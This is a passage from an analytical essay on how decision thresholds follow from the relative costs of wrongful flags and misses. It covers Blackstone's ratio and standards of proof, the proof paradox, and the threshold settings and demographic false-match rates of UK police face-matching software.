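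Maximizing F1 also makes the decision about one person depend on who else is in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the best F1 threshold flags a case with a probability of 0.1 if that is the highest probability in its batch, but not if the case is in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5. A defendant could fairly object to this, though it may be acceptable when the cases are documents.

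### Caps, floors and limited places

A legislature that cannot agree on a cost ratio might still agree to cap the false positive rate. It could then tell the agency to find as many targets as it can within the cap, and the agency would use the lowest threshold that the cap allows.

A cap still implies a cost ratio, and the ratio changes with the base rate. Suppose the cap leads to a threshold at which a score is 20 times as common among targets as among other people. With a base rate of 10%, someone at the threshold has a 69% chance of being a target, which implies a wrongful flag is 2.2 times as bad as a miss. With a base rate of 0.1%, the chance is 2%, and the same cap implies a miss is about 50 times as bad as a wrongful flag.

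A floor on precision avoids this problem, but it lets strong cases make up for weak ones. An agency that flags 100 people who each have a 99% chance of being targets can add 22 who each have a 50% chance and still have an expected precision of 90%. A threshold based on any cost ratio above 1 would exclude those 22. To protect them, the legislature would have to apply the floor to each person flagged, which amounts to setting a cost-based threshold.

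Sometimes capacity sets the threshold. It is a good reason to raise the threshold above the cost-based one, but not to lower it. A jail with room for 50 defendants awaiting trial could hold the 50 with the highest risk scores, and the threshold would be the score of the fiftieth. If that score is above the cost-based threshold, the shortage of cells leads to more misses, but the court detains nobody whose risk is too low to justify it. In a quiet week, filling every cell could mean detaining people below the cost-based threshold.

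In hiring, the limit is on how many people an employer can accept, so it sets a minimum number of flags rather than a maximum. If 100 suitable people apply for 10 jobs, the employer must reject at least 90 of them, and each of those rejections is a wrongful flag in the sense used here. A better filter can change which applicants the employer rejects, but it can't reduce the number of wrongful flags below 90.

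*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) shows that how to judge a filter depends on whether it fills a fixed number of places or applies a fixed standard. With a fixed number of places, a less noisy assessment never lowers the average quality of the people selected. With a fixed standard, more noise can raise that average even as it increases the total loss from mistakes. This happens when the noise excludes many people who only just meet the standard, which raises the average of those who remain. If ability and assessment errors are independent and normally distributed, it can happen only when a perfect assessment would pass more than about 80% of applicants. An employer with a lenient standard therefore can't conclude that its filter has improved just because its average hire is better.

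### When the probabilities are uncertain

All of these rules treat the probability as known, but an agency may know only that it lies within a range, because the data are thin or the model is too simple. For such cases, Dominitz and Manski use *regret*, which is how much worse a decision is, on average, than the best decision given the true probability. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. They write about patients and treatments, but name bail decisions and police searches as problems with the same structure.

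Suppose the cost-based threshold is t and the true probability lies somewhere between a low value and a high value on either side of it. Flagging is a mistake if the probability is below t, and the regret is proportional to the shortfall, so the worst case is t − low. Leaving the person alone is a mistake if the probability is above t, and the worst case is high − t. Flagging has the smaller worst case when t − low is less than high − t, which means that:

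(low + high) / 2 > t

The agency should therefore compare the midpoint of the range with the usual threshold. With a cost ratio of 10, the threshold is about 0.91, so the agency should not flag a person whose probability is between 0.80 and 0.98, because the midpoint is 0.89. If the agency knows nothing about the probability, the range runs from 0 to 1 and the midpoint is 0.5, so it should flag nobody if a wrongful flag is the worse error and everybody if a miss is worse.

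The midpoint rule assumes that the agency treats everyone with the same evidence alike. Manski showed in earlier work that if the agency may treat them differently, it minimizes its maximum regret by flagging only a fraction of them. Spreading risk this way could be sensible in a trial of a medicine, but few people would accept a court that detained a random 40% of defendants with the same evidence.

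A more common approach is to estimate the probability and act as if the estimate were correct. Dominitz and Manski calculated the maximum regret from doing this in a population with four equally common types of person. They measured regret on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, and searched 194,481 combinations of true probabilities for the one with the highest regret. When the two errors were equally harmful and data were unlimited, a correct model with a threshold of 0.5 had no regret. A straight-line model, which assumes that risk changes by the same amount from each type to the next, had a maximum regret of 0.34 at that threshold. Moving the threshold to 0.3 or 0.7 reduced it to 0.30, so the best threshold for correct probabilities need not be the best for a flawed model.

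These worst cases include some strange populations. When the researchers excluded populations in which risk falls from one type to the next, the straight-line model's maximum regret at 0.5 was only 0.08. An agency using minimax regret doesn't have to estimate how likely each possibility is, but it still has to decide which possibilities to consider, and that choice can matter more than the threshold.

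An agency may also be able to find out more before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for doctors who can order another test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test in between, where it is worth its risks. For a police force, the equivalent might be a second look at a photograph before an officer approaches anyone.

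### Objections to weighing the costs

The cost rule needs a common scale for very different harms, such as months in a cell and a stranger's injuries. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 article, acknowledge that people find such values hard to measure and that every method of expressing them can be criticized. They also think the approach is easier to accept for decisions about populations than about individuals. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe the balance between failing to prosecute and prosecuting too much as inherently vague.

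An agency that declines to compare the harms still has to pick a threshold, and that threshold implies a ratio between the harms. The agency doesn't need a precise ratio. People who agree only that it lies between 4 and 10 will agree about everyone who scores below 0.80 or above 0.91, and can disagree only about the people in between. Flores and colleagues similarly propose comparing models by averaging their losses over the plausible range of ratios.

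This reply won't satisfy someone who thinks that no number of prevented crimes can justify knowingly risking the punishment of an innocent person. Taken literally, that view puts the threshold at 1, and no court could convict anyone on real evidence. A more workable version keeps the standard of proof the same even when crime rises and misses become more harmful. The cost rule would lower the threshold in that case.

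The basic rule also assumes that every wrongful flag does the same harm, but a week in jail might lose one defendant a job and do another very little harm. Elkan's example of credit card fraud shows how the threshold can vary from case to case. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is at least about 40%, a $100 payment at about 15% and a $1,000 payment at about 4%.

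Ignoring such differences can lead to poor decisions. In another of Dominitz and Manski's calculations, the best thresholds for the four types of person were 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Using a single threshold for all of them gave a maximum regret of at least 0.28, even when the probabilities were correct. Ignoring the predictions and deciding from the costs alone gave a lower maximum regret, 0.20.

However, if a court set each defendant's threshold by how much detention would harm them, it would release a defendant with a good job and detain an unemployed one with the same risk. It is safer to vary the threshold with the burden of the intervention than with the person, so that a brief conversation requires less certainty than an arrest, and an arrest less than months of detention.

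The rule adds up costs across people, which can also miss part of the harm. One person being stopped ten times may be worse than ten people being stopped once each, and Wu and colleagues note that excessive prosecution can stigmatise whole communities. An agency can allow for this by raising the cost of a wrongful flag for people or places that have already had many. If a first wrongful stop is 4 times as bad as a miss and a repeat is 10 times as bad, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.91 after the first wrongful stop. This requires a record of wrongful flags, and a single employer or police force may not be able to record those made by others.

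The most practical objection is that the people who choose the threshold often don't bear the costs. Suppose that rejecting a suitable applicant costs an employer 1 unit and the applicant 5, and that a bad hire costs the employer 4. An employer that counts only its own costs will reject anyone with at least a 20% chance of being unsuitable (1 / (1 + 4)). If it also counted the applicant's loss, the threshold would be 60% (6 / (6 + 4)). Wu and colleagues make a similar point about credit, judging that refusing deserving applicants does more social harm than lending to some who cannot repay.

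Both calculations use the same formula, but with different people's costs. A patient can weigh a treatment's side effects against its benefits because both fall on the same person, but a rejected applicant has no say in the employer's threshold. One remedy is to let someone other than the employer set it. Dominitz and Manski show that when the predictions are correct, having one party estimate the probabilities and another set the thresholds works as well as choosing the model and threshold together. A vendor could then supply calibrated scores while a court or legislature decided the cost ratio. If the model is flawed, separating the two choices can give worse results, so whoever sets the threshold would also need to know how the model fails.

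## How much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal

For centuries, lawyers have proposed ratios for how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Convicting an innocent person is a wrongful flag, and acquitting a guilty one is a miss. The best-known ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Interpreted as a comparison of harms, this means a wrongful conviction is at least ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

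### Ten, and the other numbers

*n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a tongue-in-cheek but heavily footnoted survey, collects dozens of rival figures. The table gives six, with the threshold each implies if we read it as how many times worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal.

| Source | Guilty people freed per innocent person spared | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Voltaire, in one translation | 2 | 0.67 |
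| Matthew Hale, 17th century | 5 | 0.83 |
| William Blackstone, 1760s | 10 | 0.91 |
| John Fortescue, 1471 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Benjamin Franklin, 1785 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Moses Maimonides, 12th century | 1,000 | 0.999 |

The numbers differ far more than the thresholds they imply. Blackstone and Fortescue, for example, would disagree only about defendants whose probability of guilt lies between 0.91 and 0.95. Hale, Fortescue and Maimonides were writing about executions, whereas Blackstone's maxim covers any kind of suffering.

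American courts have not settled on a figure either. Volokh found state courts endorsing ratios from 1 in Florida and Pennsylvania to 100 in Oklahoma. The US Supreme Court cited Fortescue, Hale and Blackstone in 1895 without choosing between their ratios, and in 1978 it called ten "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption". Scholars are still reworking the maxim, as in *The Blackstone ratio, modified* (*Journal of Theoretical Politics*, 2025).

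### Standards of proof as thresholds

In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan applied decision theory to verdicts. *The Uncertainty of Proof* restates his formula, which is the threshold from the previous section, based on the harm each kind of error does. In Kaplan's view, "beyond reasonable doubt" is a high threshold because convicting an innocent person does much more harm than acquitting a guilty one.

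The threshold for conviction need not rise with the severity of the sentence. A longer sentence makes a wrongful conviction worse, but crimes that carry long sentences usually do great harm, so a wrongful acquittal is worse too. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same. Severity does matter when a penalty is too harsh even for the guilty. A juror who thinks it worse to hang a thief than to free him should acquit however strong the evidence is, and in Blackstone's time death was the only penalty for many crimes.

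Higher standards of proof require more confidence. The table's figures for the two highest standards are those the philosopher of law Larry Laudan uses in *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2018). They have no official status.

| Standard | What it typically permits in the US | Probability often attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | No agreed figure |
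| Probable cause | An arrest or a search warrant | No agreed figure |
| Balance of probabilities | A verdict in most civil cases | Over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A verdict in civil cases about fraud or wills | About 70% |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% or more |

The balance of probabilities standard treats the two errors as equally bad, which suits a dispute over money, where one side's loss is the other's gain. Standards below 50% imply that failing to act against a guilty person is the worse error. If reasonable suspicion meant a 25% chance of guilt, failing to stop an offender would be three times as bad as stopping an innocent person.

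Courts have adjusted the ratio for burdens other than punishment. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to extend the maxim to committing people to mental hospitals, partly because an ill person who goes untreated is not necessarily better off free. According to Volokh, a federal appeals court suggested in 1992 that the ratio for commitment might be three or five to one. That would put the threshold at 0.75 or 0.83.

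Even so, judges generally refuse to put numbers on the standards. They rarely tell jurors how high a probability reasonable doubt requires, although one appeals court called the standard a "constitutional cornerstone" (cited in Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019). In McCullough v. State (1983), the Nevada Supreme Court reversed a conviction after the trial judge had placed reasonable doubt at about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that a precise figure for probable cause "may not be helpful" (quoted in Findley, 2018, in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*).

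Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, argues that numerical methods conflict with other values of a trial, even where they would make verdicts more accurate. Jurors have little practice at expressing partial certainty as a number, so the choice between 0.33 and 0.43 may be chance. Facts that are easy to count can also crowd out facts that are not. Findley sees the reasonable doubt standard as a statement of values that makes even a juror who thinks the defendant "did it" hesitate before convicting.

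These objections apply to a juror doing calculations in a particular case. They are weaker against a legislature that uses Kaplan's formula to decide how demanding the standard should be, and Tribe himself thought lawmakers were more likely to use such a model. Avoiding numbers also makes it impossible to check whether jurors apply the standard the law intends. Findley cites research in which some jurors, depending on the wording of the judge's instruction, took proof beyond a reasonable doubt to be less demanding than the civil standards.

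### Why ten to one in costs is not ten to one in errors

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that convicting at a threshold of 0.91 can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries can tell guilty from innocent defendants and how many defendants are guilty. It is therefore a mistake to read Blackstone's maxim as a target for the number of errors, with ten guilty people freed for every innocent person convicted. Uhl (2023), in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free*, makes this mistake by suggesting that a court convicting at 90% certainty would ideally produce results in line with the ten-to-one rule.

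Suppose that 1,000 people stand trial. Based on the evidence, the probability of guilt is 0.98 for 600 of them, 0.85 for 300 and 0.30 for 100. If those probabilities are calibrated, 873 are guilty and 127 are innocent.

| | Threshold of 0.91 | Threshold of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| People convicted | 600 | 900 |
| Innocent people convicted | 12 | 57 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 285 | 30 |
| Wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction | 24 | 0.5 |
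| Precision | 98% | 94% |
| Recall | 67% | 97% |
| Total cost if a wrongful conviction is 10 times as bad | 405 | 600 |
| Total cost if the errors are equally bad | 297 | 87 |

With the 0.91 threshold, the court frees 24 guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, although the threshold is based on treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If the evidence instead gave 900 defendants a 0.92 probability of guilt and 100 a 0.05 probability, the same threshold would convict 72 innocent people and acquit 5 guilty ones.

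A court that considers a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would do worse by its own values if it aimed for ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction. In the first example, it would have to convict about 70 of the 300 defendants whose probability of guilt is 0.85 and acquit the other 230 on equally strong evidence. In total, it would convict about 22 innocent people and acquit about 225 guilty ones, which is as harmful as about 450 wrongful acquittals, instead of 405. A target ratio also doesn't limit the number of errors, since a system with 50 wrongful convictions and 500 wrongful acquittals meets it as well as one with 1 and 10.

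### The argument for the maxim

The case for a demanding standard of proof rests on three premises:

1. Convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.
2. It is many times worse.
3. A demanding standard still does less harm than a lenient one after offenders, police and legislators have adjusted to it.

The simplest argument that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal is that it punishes an innocent person and usually leaves the real offender free as well. Uhl reports another argument, from Halvorsen, that the state itself injures an innocent person it punishes, but only fails to prevent the crimes of a guilty person it frees. The law similarly distinguishes pushing someone into deep water from failing to rescue them. Other writers add that the state owes an acquittal to a particular innocent defendant, while it is hard to say to whom it owes the punishment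 of a guilty one.

This second ground doesn't depend on counting harms, but it doesn't give a ratio either. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complained that writers kept raising the ratio, from several to ten, a hundred and a thousand, until some demanded absolute certainty and nobody could be punished. His objection is a good one against letting the ratio rise without limit, but it is weak against a ratio of ten to one.

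The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected to the maxim in two ways. His better argument was that everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing. How heavily to weigh a wrongful conviction against a wrongful acquittal may differ between shoplifting and serial murder. He also compared the maxim to arming soldiers with bad guns so that they would miss ten enemies rather than hit one friend. That comparison is unfair, because a high threshold for conviction is more like an order to hold fire until the target is clear.

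Bentham also argued that the innocent could be protected without letting the guilty go free. When the evidence is fixed, a court has to trade one error against the other, but better evidence eases that trade-off. Suppose further investigation sorted the 300 defendants whose probability of guilt is 0.85 into 250 at 0.98 and 50 at 0.20. The court would then acquit 40 guilty people instead of 285 but convict 17 innocent people instead of 12, and the total harm would fall from 405 to 210. Findley would focus reform on investigations and trials that separate the guilty from the innocent more reliably.

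#### How many times worse

Laudan accepts that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal but thinks it is nowhere near ten times as bad. He estimates that a serial offender who is wrongly acquitted commits 1.2 serious crimes in the three years he would otherwise have spent in prison. He counts a wrongful conviction as 2.2 units of harm, 1 to the person convicted and 1.2 from the real offender's further crimes. Kaplan's formula then gives a conviction threshold of 65%. First-time offenders reoffend about a third as often, so Laudan reduces the harm of wrongly acquitting them to 0.4, which raises the threshold to 85%. He would therefore keep proof beyond reasonable doubt for first-time offenders and try serial offenders by the "clear and convincing" standard.

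The calculation depends heavily on treating a wrongful conviction and a violent crime as equal harms. Findley objects that violent crimes range from premeditated murder to an unwanted shove, and that most are closer to the shove. The real offender's crimes should also count against a wrongful conviction only if acquitting the innocent defendant would have led the police to the real offender. If he would have stayed free either way, the harm of convicting is 1, the benefit of convicting a guilty person is 1.2, and the threshold drops to 45%. Courts would then convict people who were probably innocent, which suggests that 1 is far too low for years of undeserved imprisonment. To justify a threshold of 91%, a wrongful conviction would have to be as bad as 12 of the crimes that a rightful one prevents. That is plausible if those crimes are mostly scuffles, but much less plausible if they are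 rapes.

The figure of 1.2 is also open to doubt. Findley cites a National Research Council review in which most studies found that imprisonment reduces crime only slightly, and notes that prison may make some people more likely to reoffend. The most active offenders are the most likely to be in prison already, so extra convictions would tend to be of less active ones. If a conviction prevented 0.3 crimes instead of 1.2, a wrongful conviction would need to be only three times as bad as one of those crimes to justify 91%.

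Laudan defends the double standard by pointing out that judges already give repeat offenders longer sentences. But a judge sentences people after the court has found them guilty, whereas a lower standard of proof would apply to people who may have done nothing this time. An innocent man with a record would be easier to convict than one without, and the police are already more likely to suspect him. Findley considers the proposal unconstitutional, as does Paul Cassell, a fellow law professor whom Findley counts among the maxim's critics.

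Scholars also disagree about how many guilty people the present standard frees. Laudan points to Scotland, where juries could return a verdict of "not proven" as well as "not guilty", and where 15% of acquittals were "not proven". He reads these as cases in which the jury thought the defendant probably guilty, though in *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent* (2015) he concedes that such inferences are imprecise. Findley answers that nobody knows why a jury acquits. *Laudan's Error* finds Laudan's two main complaints about reasonable doubt inconsistent, because he holds both that it measures only jurors' confidence, and so isn't a genuine standard of proof, and that it demands too much evidence.

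Most of the errors may occur outside jury verdicts. More than 95% of US convictions come from guilty pleas, and Findley argues that prosecutors with weak cases often offer a bargain instead of dropping the charge. If a defendant faces a 0.8 probability of a 20-year sentence at trial, a plea deal for 16 years looks rational to both sides. The strength of the evidence then affects the length of the sentence more than whether the defendant is convicted, and an innocent defendant may accept a short sentence that no jury would have imposed. A high standard of proof at trial protects such a defendant only indirectly, by improving the plea offer.

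#### Effects on the whole system

The most far-reaching criticism comes from the law professor Daniel Epps, in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015). Epps argues that even if one wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as one wrongful acquittal, it doesn't follow that courts should favour acquittal, because the standard of proof also affects how people behave outside the courtroom. If more guilty people go free, crime may increase, leading to more trials and more chances to convict innocent people. Legislators may make up for the lower chance of conviction with longer sentences, which wrongly convicted people will also serve. A conviction may also carry more stigma if people believe that courts rarely convict innocent people.

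Among the 1,000 defendants, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.91 cuts wrongful convictions from 57 to 12, so the number of similar defendants would have to rise almost fivefold to cancel the gain. Guilty defendants' chance of conviction falls from 97% to 67%, so sentences would have to be 43% longer to keep their expected punishment the same. The 12 innocent people would then serve as much time in total as 17 would have served before, still far less than the 57 would have served. The gain would be smaller and easier to cancel if the evidence were less clear-cut or the change in the threshold were smaller.

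Epps's critics mostly accepted the system-wide approach but disputed the results. Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, argued that the maxim also benefits innocent defendants by promoting equality, and that many of the pressures Epps described would exist under any standard. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur cited happiness research suggesting that being convicted at all affects a person's wellbeing much more than the length of the sentence does. If so, longer sentences for a few innocent people matter less than acquittals for many. Laura Appleman stressed the special position of a defendant who faces the state and may lose liberty or even life.

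In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* (2016), Epps conceded that his analysis had been one-sided and had not shown that the maxim harms innocent people on balance. He called it premature to propose any change to the justice system. But he maintained that Johnson had ignored the possibility that more crime would lead to more wrongful convictions, and that comparing two errors in a single case could not settle how to design a whole system. He is right, because the cost rule finds the best threshold for a fixed group of defendants. If the threshold changes who ends up in court, somebody has to estimate that change. Nobody has shown that these effects are large enough to reverse the ordinary argument, so they justify studying the system but not yet lowering the standard.

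### What the public thinks

Jurors are drawn from the public, and many people don't share Blackstone's view. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, report national surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, most of whom considered wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. The share was 63%, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, and included majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A sizeable minority thought wrongful acquittals were worse.

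These attitudes are linked to verdicts. In one of Garrett and Mitchell's studies, mock jurors saw the same evidence, and 58% of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful convictions. The two groups may have applied different thresholds or read the evidence differently. In a later experiment, a defence lawyer reminded mock jurors of Blackstone's maxim. The Wilson Center reports that the reminder has not so far shifted jurors inclined to convict. Garrett and Mitchell conclude that courts should rely less on the reasonable-doubt instruction and more on screening weak cases before trial.

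Other surveys have had different results. Uhl reviews international data in which most people in the great majority of countries thought it worse to convict an innocent person. That share fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points between 1985 and 2006, but in Germany it was still about 77% in 2016. Much of the difference between surveys probably comes from the question, since people who have to pick the worse error cannot say that the two are equal. Framing also matters. In a study by Scurich, 85% of participants were more averse to wrongful convictions than to wrongful acquittals in the abstract, but only 75% were when they had to choose between being wrongly convicted themselves and being the victim of someone wrongly acquitted.

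People also seem to weigh the errors differently when they judge a law instead of a maxim. Bystranowski and Hannikainen (2023) asked 2,492 people about "proxy crimes", acts that a legislature bans because they tend to accompany some other crime, such as travel to a region where terrorists train. Support depended mainly on how many innocent people the law would catch, and much less on how many guilty people it would miss. Yet participants explained their answers by how well the law fought crime. Survey answers about the maxim are therefore weak evidence of how heavily people would weigh a wrongful conviction against a wrongful acquittal in practice. Even if respondents rate the two errors as equally bad, that is a poor reason to convict at a 50% probability of guilt.

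### Why a high probability may not be proof

Everything so far assumes that a court should convict once the probability of guilt is high enough. The *proof paradox* challenges that assumption. In a version of an example by the legal scholar Charles Nesson, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard while the other one hides. The only evidence is a recording too blurred to identify anybody. Prosecutors charge one of the prisoners, who is 99% likely to be guilty.

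The 99% probability that each prisoner is guilty is well above Blackstone's threshold, but many people think the court should acquit. The same people would convict on the word of a credible witness, even if it made guilt only 95% likely. Under a rule that minimizes total harm, the court should convict the prisoners. Convicting all 100 would punish one innocent person, while acquitting them all would free 99 guilty ones. If a wrongful acquittal counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful conviction as 10, convicting them all does 10 units of harm and acquitting them all does 99.

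One explanation is that the statistic doesn't depend on what this prisoner did. It would be 99% whether he attacked the guard or hid, whereas a witness who saw him hide would probably have said so. Another is that a prisoner who expects to be convicted whatever he does has less reason to stay out of the attack. A third uses Michael Risinger's account of belief, which Findley describes. In it, people believe something to the extent that they would be surprised to find it false. People wouldn't be very surprised to learn that the prisoner on trial was the one who hid, since somebody did. If the witness turned out to be wrong, they would want to know how that had happened.

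Defenders of the cost rule can reply that the 99% is not the true probability, because prosecutors normally have more specific evidence and its absence may be a sign of innocence. This reply works for many real cases but not for the prison yard, where the example rules out other evidence. Defenders can also accept the conclusion and point out that refusing to convict at 99% while convicting at 95% leads to more mistakes. Courts do rely on one kind of statistical evidence, DNA matches, but a match differs from the count of prisoners because it would probably not have occurred if the sample had come from someone else.

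The same distinction applies to scores. A risk score based on age, address and past arrests resembles the count of prisoners. Even if a score of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, one in a hundred people with that profile did nothing, and that person gets the same score as the other 99. The score could therefore justify an investigation but not a conviction. A face match is closer to a witness's testimony, because the software would probably have given a lower score if the face were someone else's. But a match with a face at the scene doesn't prove that the suspect committed the crime.

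The difficulty is greater at a bail hearing, because the judge has to predict what the defendant will do. No witness can have seen a future act, so any estimate must rest on how similar people have behaved. Someone who thinks that statistics alone can never justify locking a person up must object to detention based on predicted crime, however accurate the prediction. Those who accept such detention need to explain why it can be justified on weaker grounds than punishment, even though both may mean being held in the same conditions.

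## How a face-matching threshold decides who is wrongly flagged

A face match can be evidence comparable to a witness's testimony only if the software rarely gives strangers a high score, and the threshold determines which scores count as high. In 2024 British police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of the country's custody photographs, then lowered it again about a month later. A test of the same software shows the benefits and drawbacks of each setting, and whom it affects.

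### How a search of custody photographs works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that UK police took of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, a phone or social media, can run it through Cognitec's software, which lists the stored faces that most resemble it. Police make around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence, and a trained operator and an investigator examine it before anyone acts.

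The list depends on the maximum number of candidates and the threshold for the similarity score. With no threshold, the software returns the closest faces in the database even if the person in the picture isn't there.

With live street cameras, a false match harms the passer-by. In a search of stored photographs, it harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. It does not harm the person in the submitted picture. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime. A miss occurs when the person in the picture is in the database but not on the list of possible matches, so the police lose a lead.

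### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software for the Home Office and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. They mixed the volunteers' custody-style photographs with about 180,000 "filler" photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men.

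The testers measured recall with 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the database. They ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's photograph removed from the database. The false match rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one stranger, so it is a false positive rate per search rather than per person.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it would also have returned strangers in all of the other 3,914 searches. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises. The last column is calculated by assuming that 10% of the people police search for are in the database.

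| Threshold | Recall | False match rate | Precision if 10% are in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 46% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 100% |

On that assumption, 1,000 searches include 100 people who are in the database and 900 who are not. At a threshold of 0.70, the software finds nearly all of the 100 but also returns strangers for 293 of the 900, so when a search returns anyone, it returns the right person only about a quarter of the time. At 0.80, it returns strangers for 24 of the 900, and precision rises to 80%.

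Police have not published the real share. If it were 50%, precision would be 75% at a threshold of 0.70 and 97% at 0.80. The calculation counts a search as correct if the right person is on the list, even when strangers are on it too, so precision per person flagged would be lower.

The same figures show how bad each error must be relative to the other to justify a given threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 prevents a false match in 269 of every 1,000 searches and misses about one more person. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 prevents a false match in about 22 more and misses another one to two people. A police force should therefore stay at 0.80 only if it considers a missed identification at least 14 times as bad as a false match. It should go up to 0.90 only if it considers a false match about three times as bad as a missed identification. If the two errors are equally bad, 0.85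 is the best of the five settings.

An officer may dismiss a stranger's face in seconds, so a false match would do little harm, which would support a low threshold. But officers may not do this reliably.

### The gap shrinks while the ratio grows

The overall rates hide large differences between groups. The table compares searches for Black women and white women who were not in the database.

| Threshold | False match rate, Black women | False match rate, white women | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
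|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 | about 100 |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | none |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the gap from 57 points to 10, but it increases the ratio from about 5 to about 100. A police chief could cite the smaller gap to argue that the higher threshold is fairer, while a campaigner could cite the larger ratio to argue that it is more discriminatory.

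Both trends could come from a fixed difference in how the software scores the two groups. Suppose that the best score any stranger gets in a search follows a bell curve, with the same shape for both groups but centered on a higher score for Black women than for white women. The rates at 0.70 and 0.75 imply that the curves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the rates at 0.80 imply about 1.8. As the threshold rises into the upper tails of the curves, both rates approach zero, so the gap between them shrinks. But the rate for white women falls by a larger proportion, so the ratio increases.

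The ratio of 100 is also imprecise. The rate for white women at the 0.80 threshold probably comes from a single false match in about 800 searches, and rounding alone would allow any ratio from 66 to 198. The rate for Black women is more reliable, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Even so, the finding that Black women have far more false matches than white women is secure.

The rates and the gap are better guides than the ratio for choosing a threshold, because they measure how often the software lists strangers. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes 617 false matches per 1,000 searches for Black women and 148 for white women. The National Physical Laboratory also notes that a higher threshold increases the relative imbalance but makes false matches rarer for every group. A large ratio is still a good reason to look for better software, since it shows that the product works much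 worse for some people than for others.

The false match rate varied by sex and age as well as race. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.5% for Black people overall but 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian people, it was 5.3% for men and 3.0% for women, though chance could explain that difference. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

At a threshold of 0.90 nobody had a false match, but the groups differed in recall instead. The software found 99% of Asian men who were in the database but only 83% of Black men. These misses harm the victims of any offenders among the missed men, not the men themselves, because the victims' cases are less likely to lead to a suspect. At 0.85 the differences were small on both measures. For every combination of race and sex, recall was between 95.3% and 99.6% and the false match rate was at most 1.2%.

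The rates describe searches for each group, but the people harmed are those whose faces the software wrongly returns. Most of them belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so the number of people wrongly flagged in a group also depends on how often police search for members of that group. The laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, 37% of the top-ranked strangers would be Black women if police searched equally often for all six groups. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, 9% would be Black women, who made up only 1% of arrests, and 29% would be White men, who made up 69%. The laboratory concluded that whom the police search for can matter more than bias in the software.

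### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

The national database is about 106 times the size of the one in the test, so each search has many more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) gives the rule that a low false match rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of stored faces. By that rule, the rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 21%. If 10% of the people searched for are in the database, precision would fall from 98% to roughly a third.

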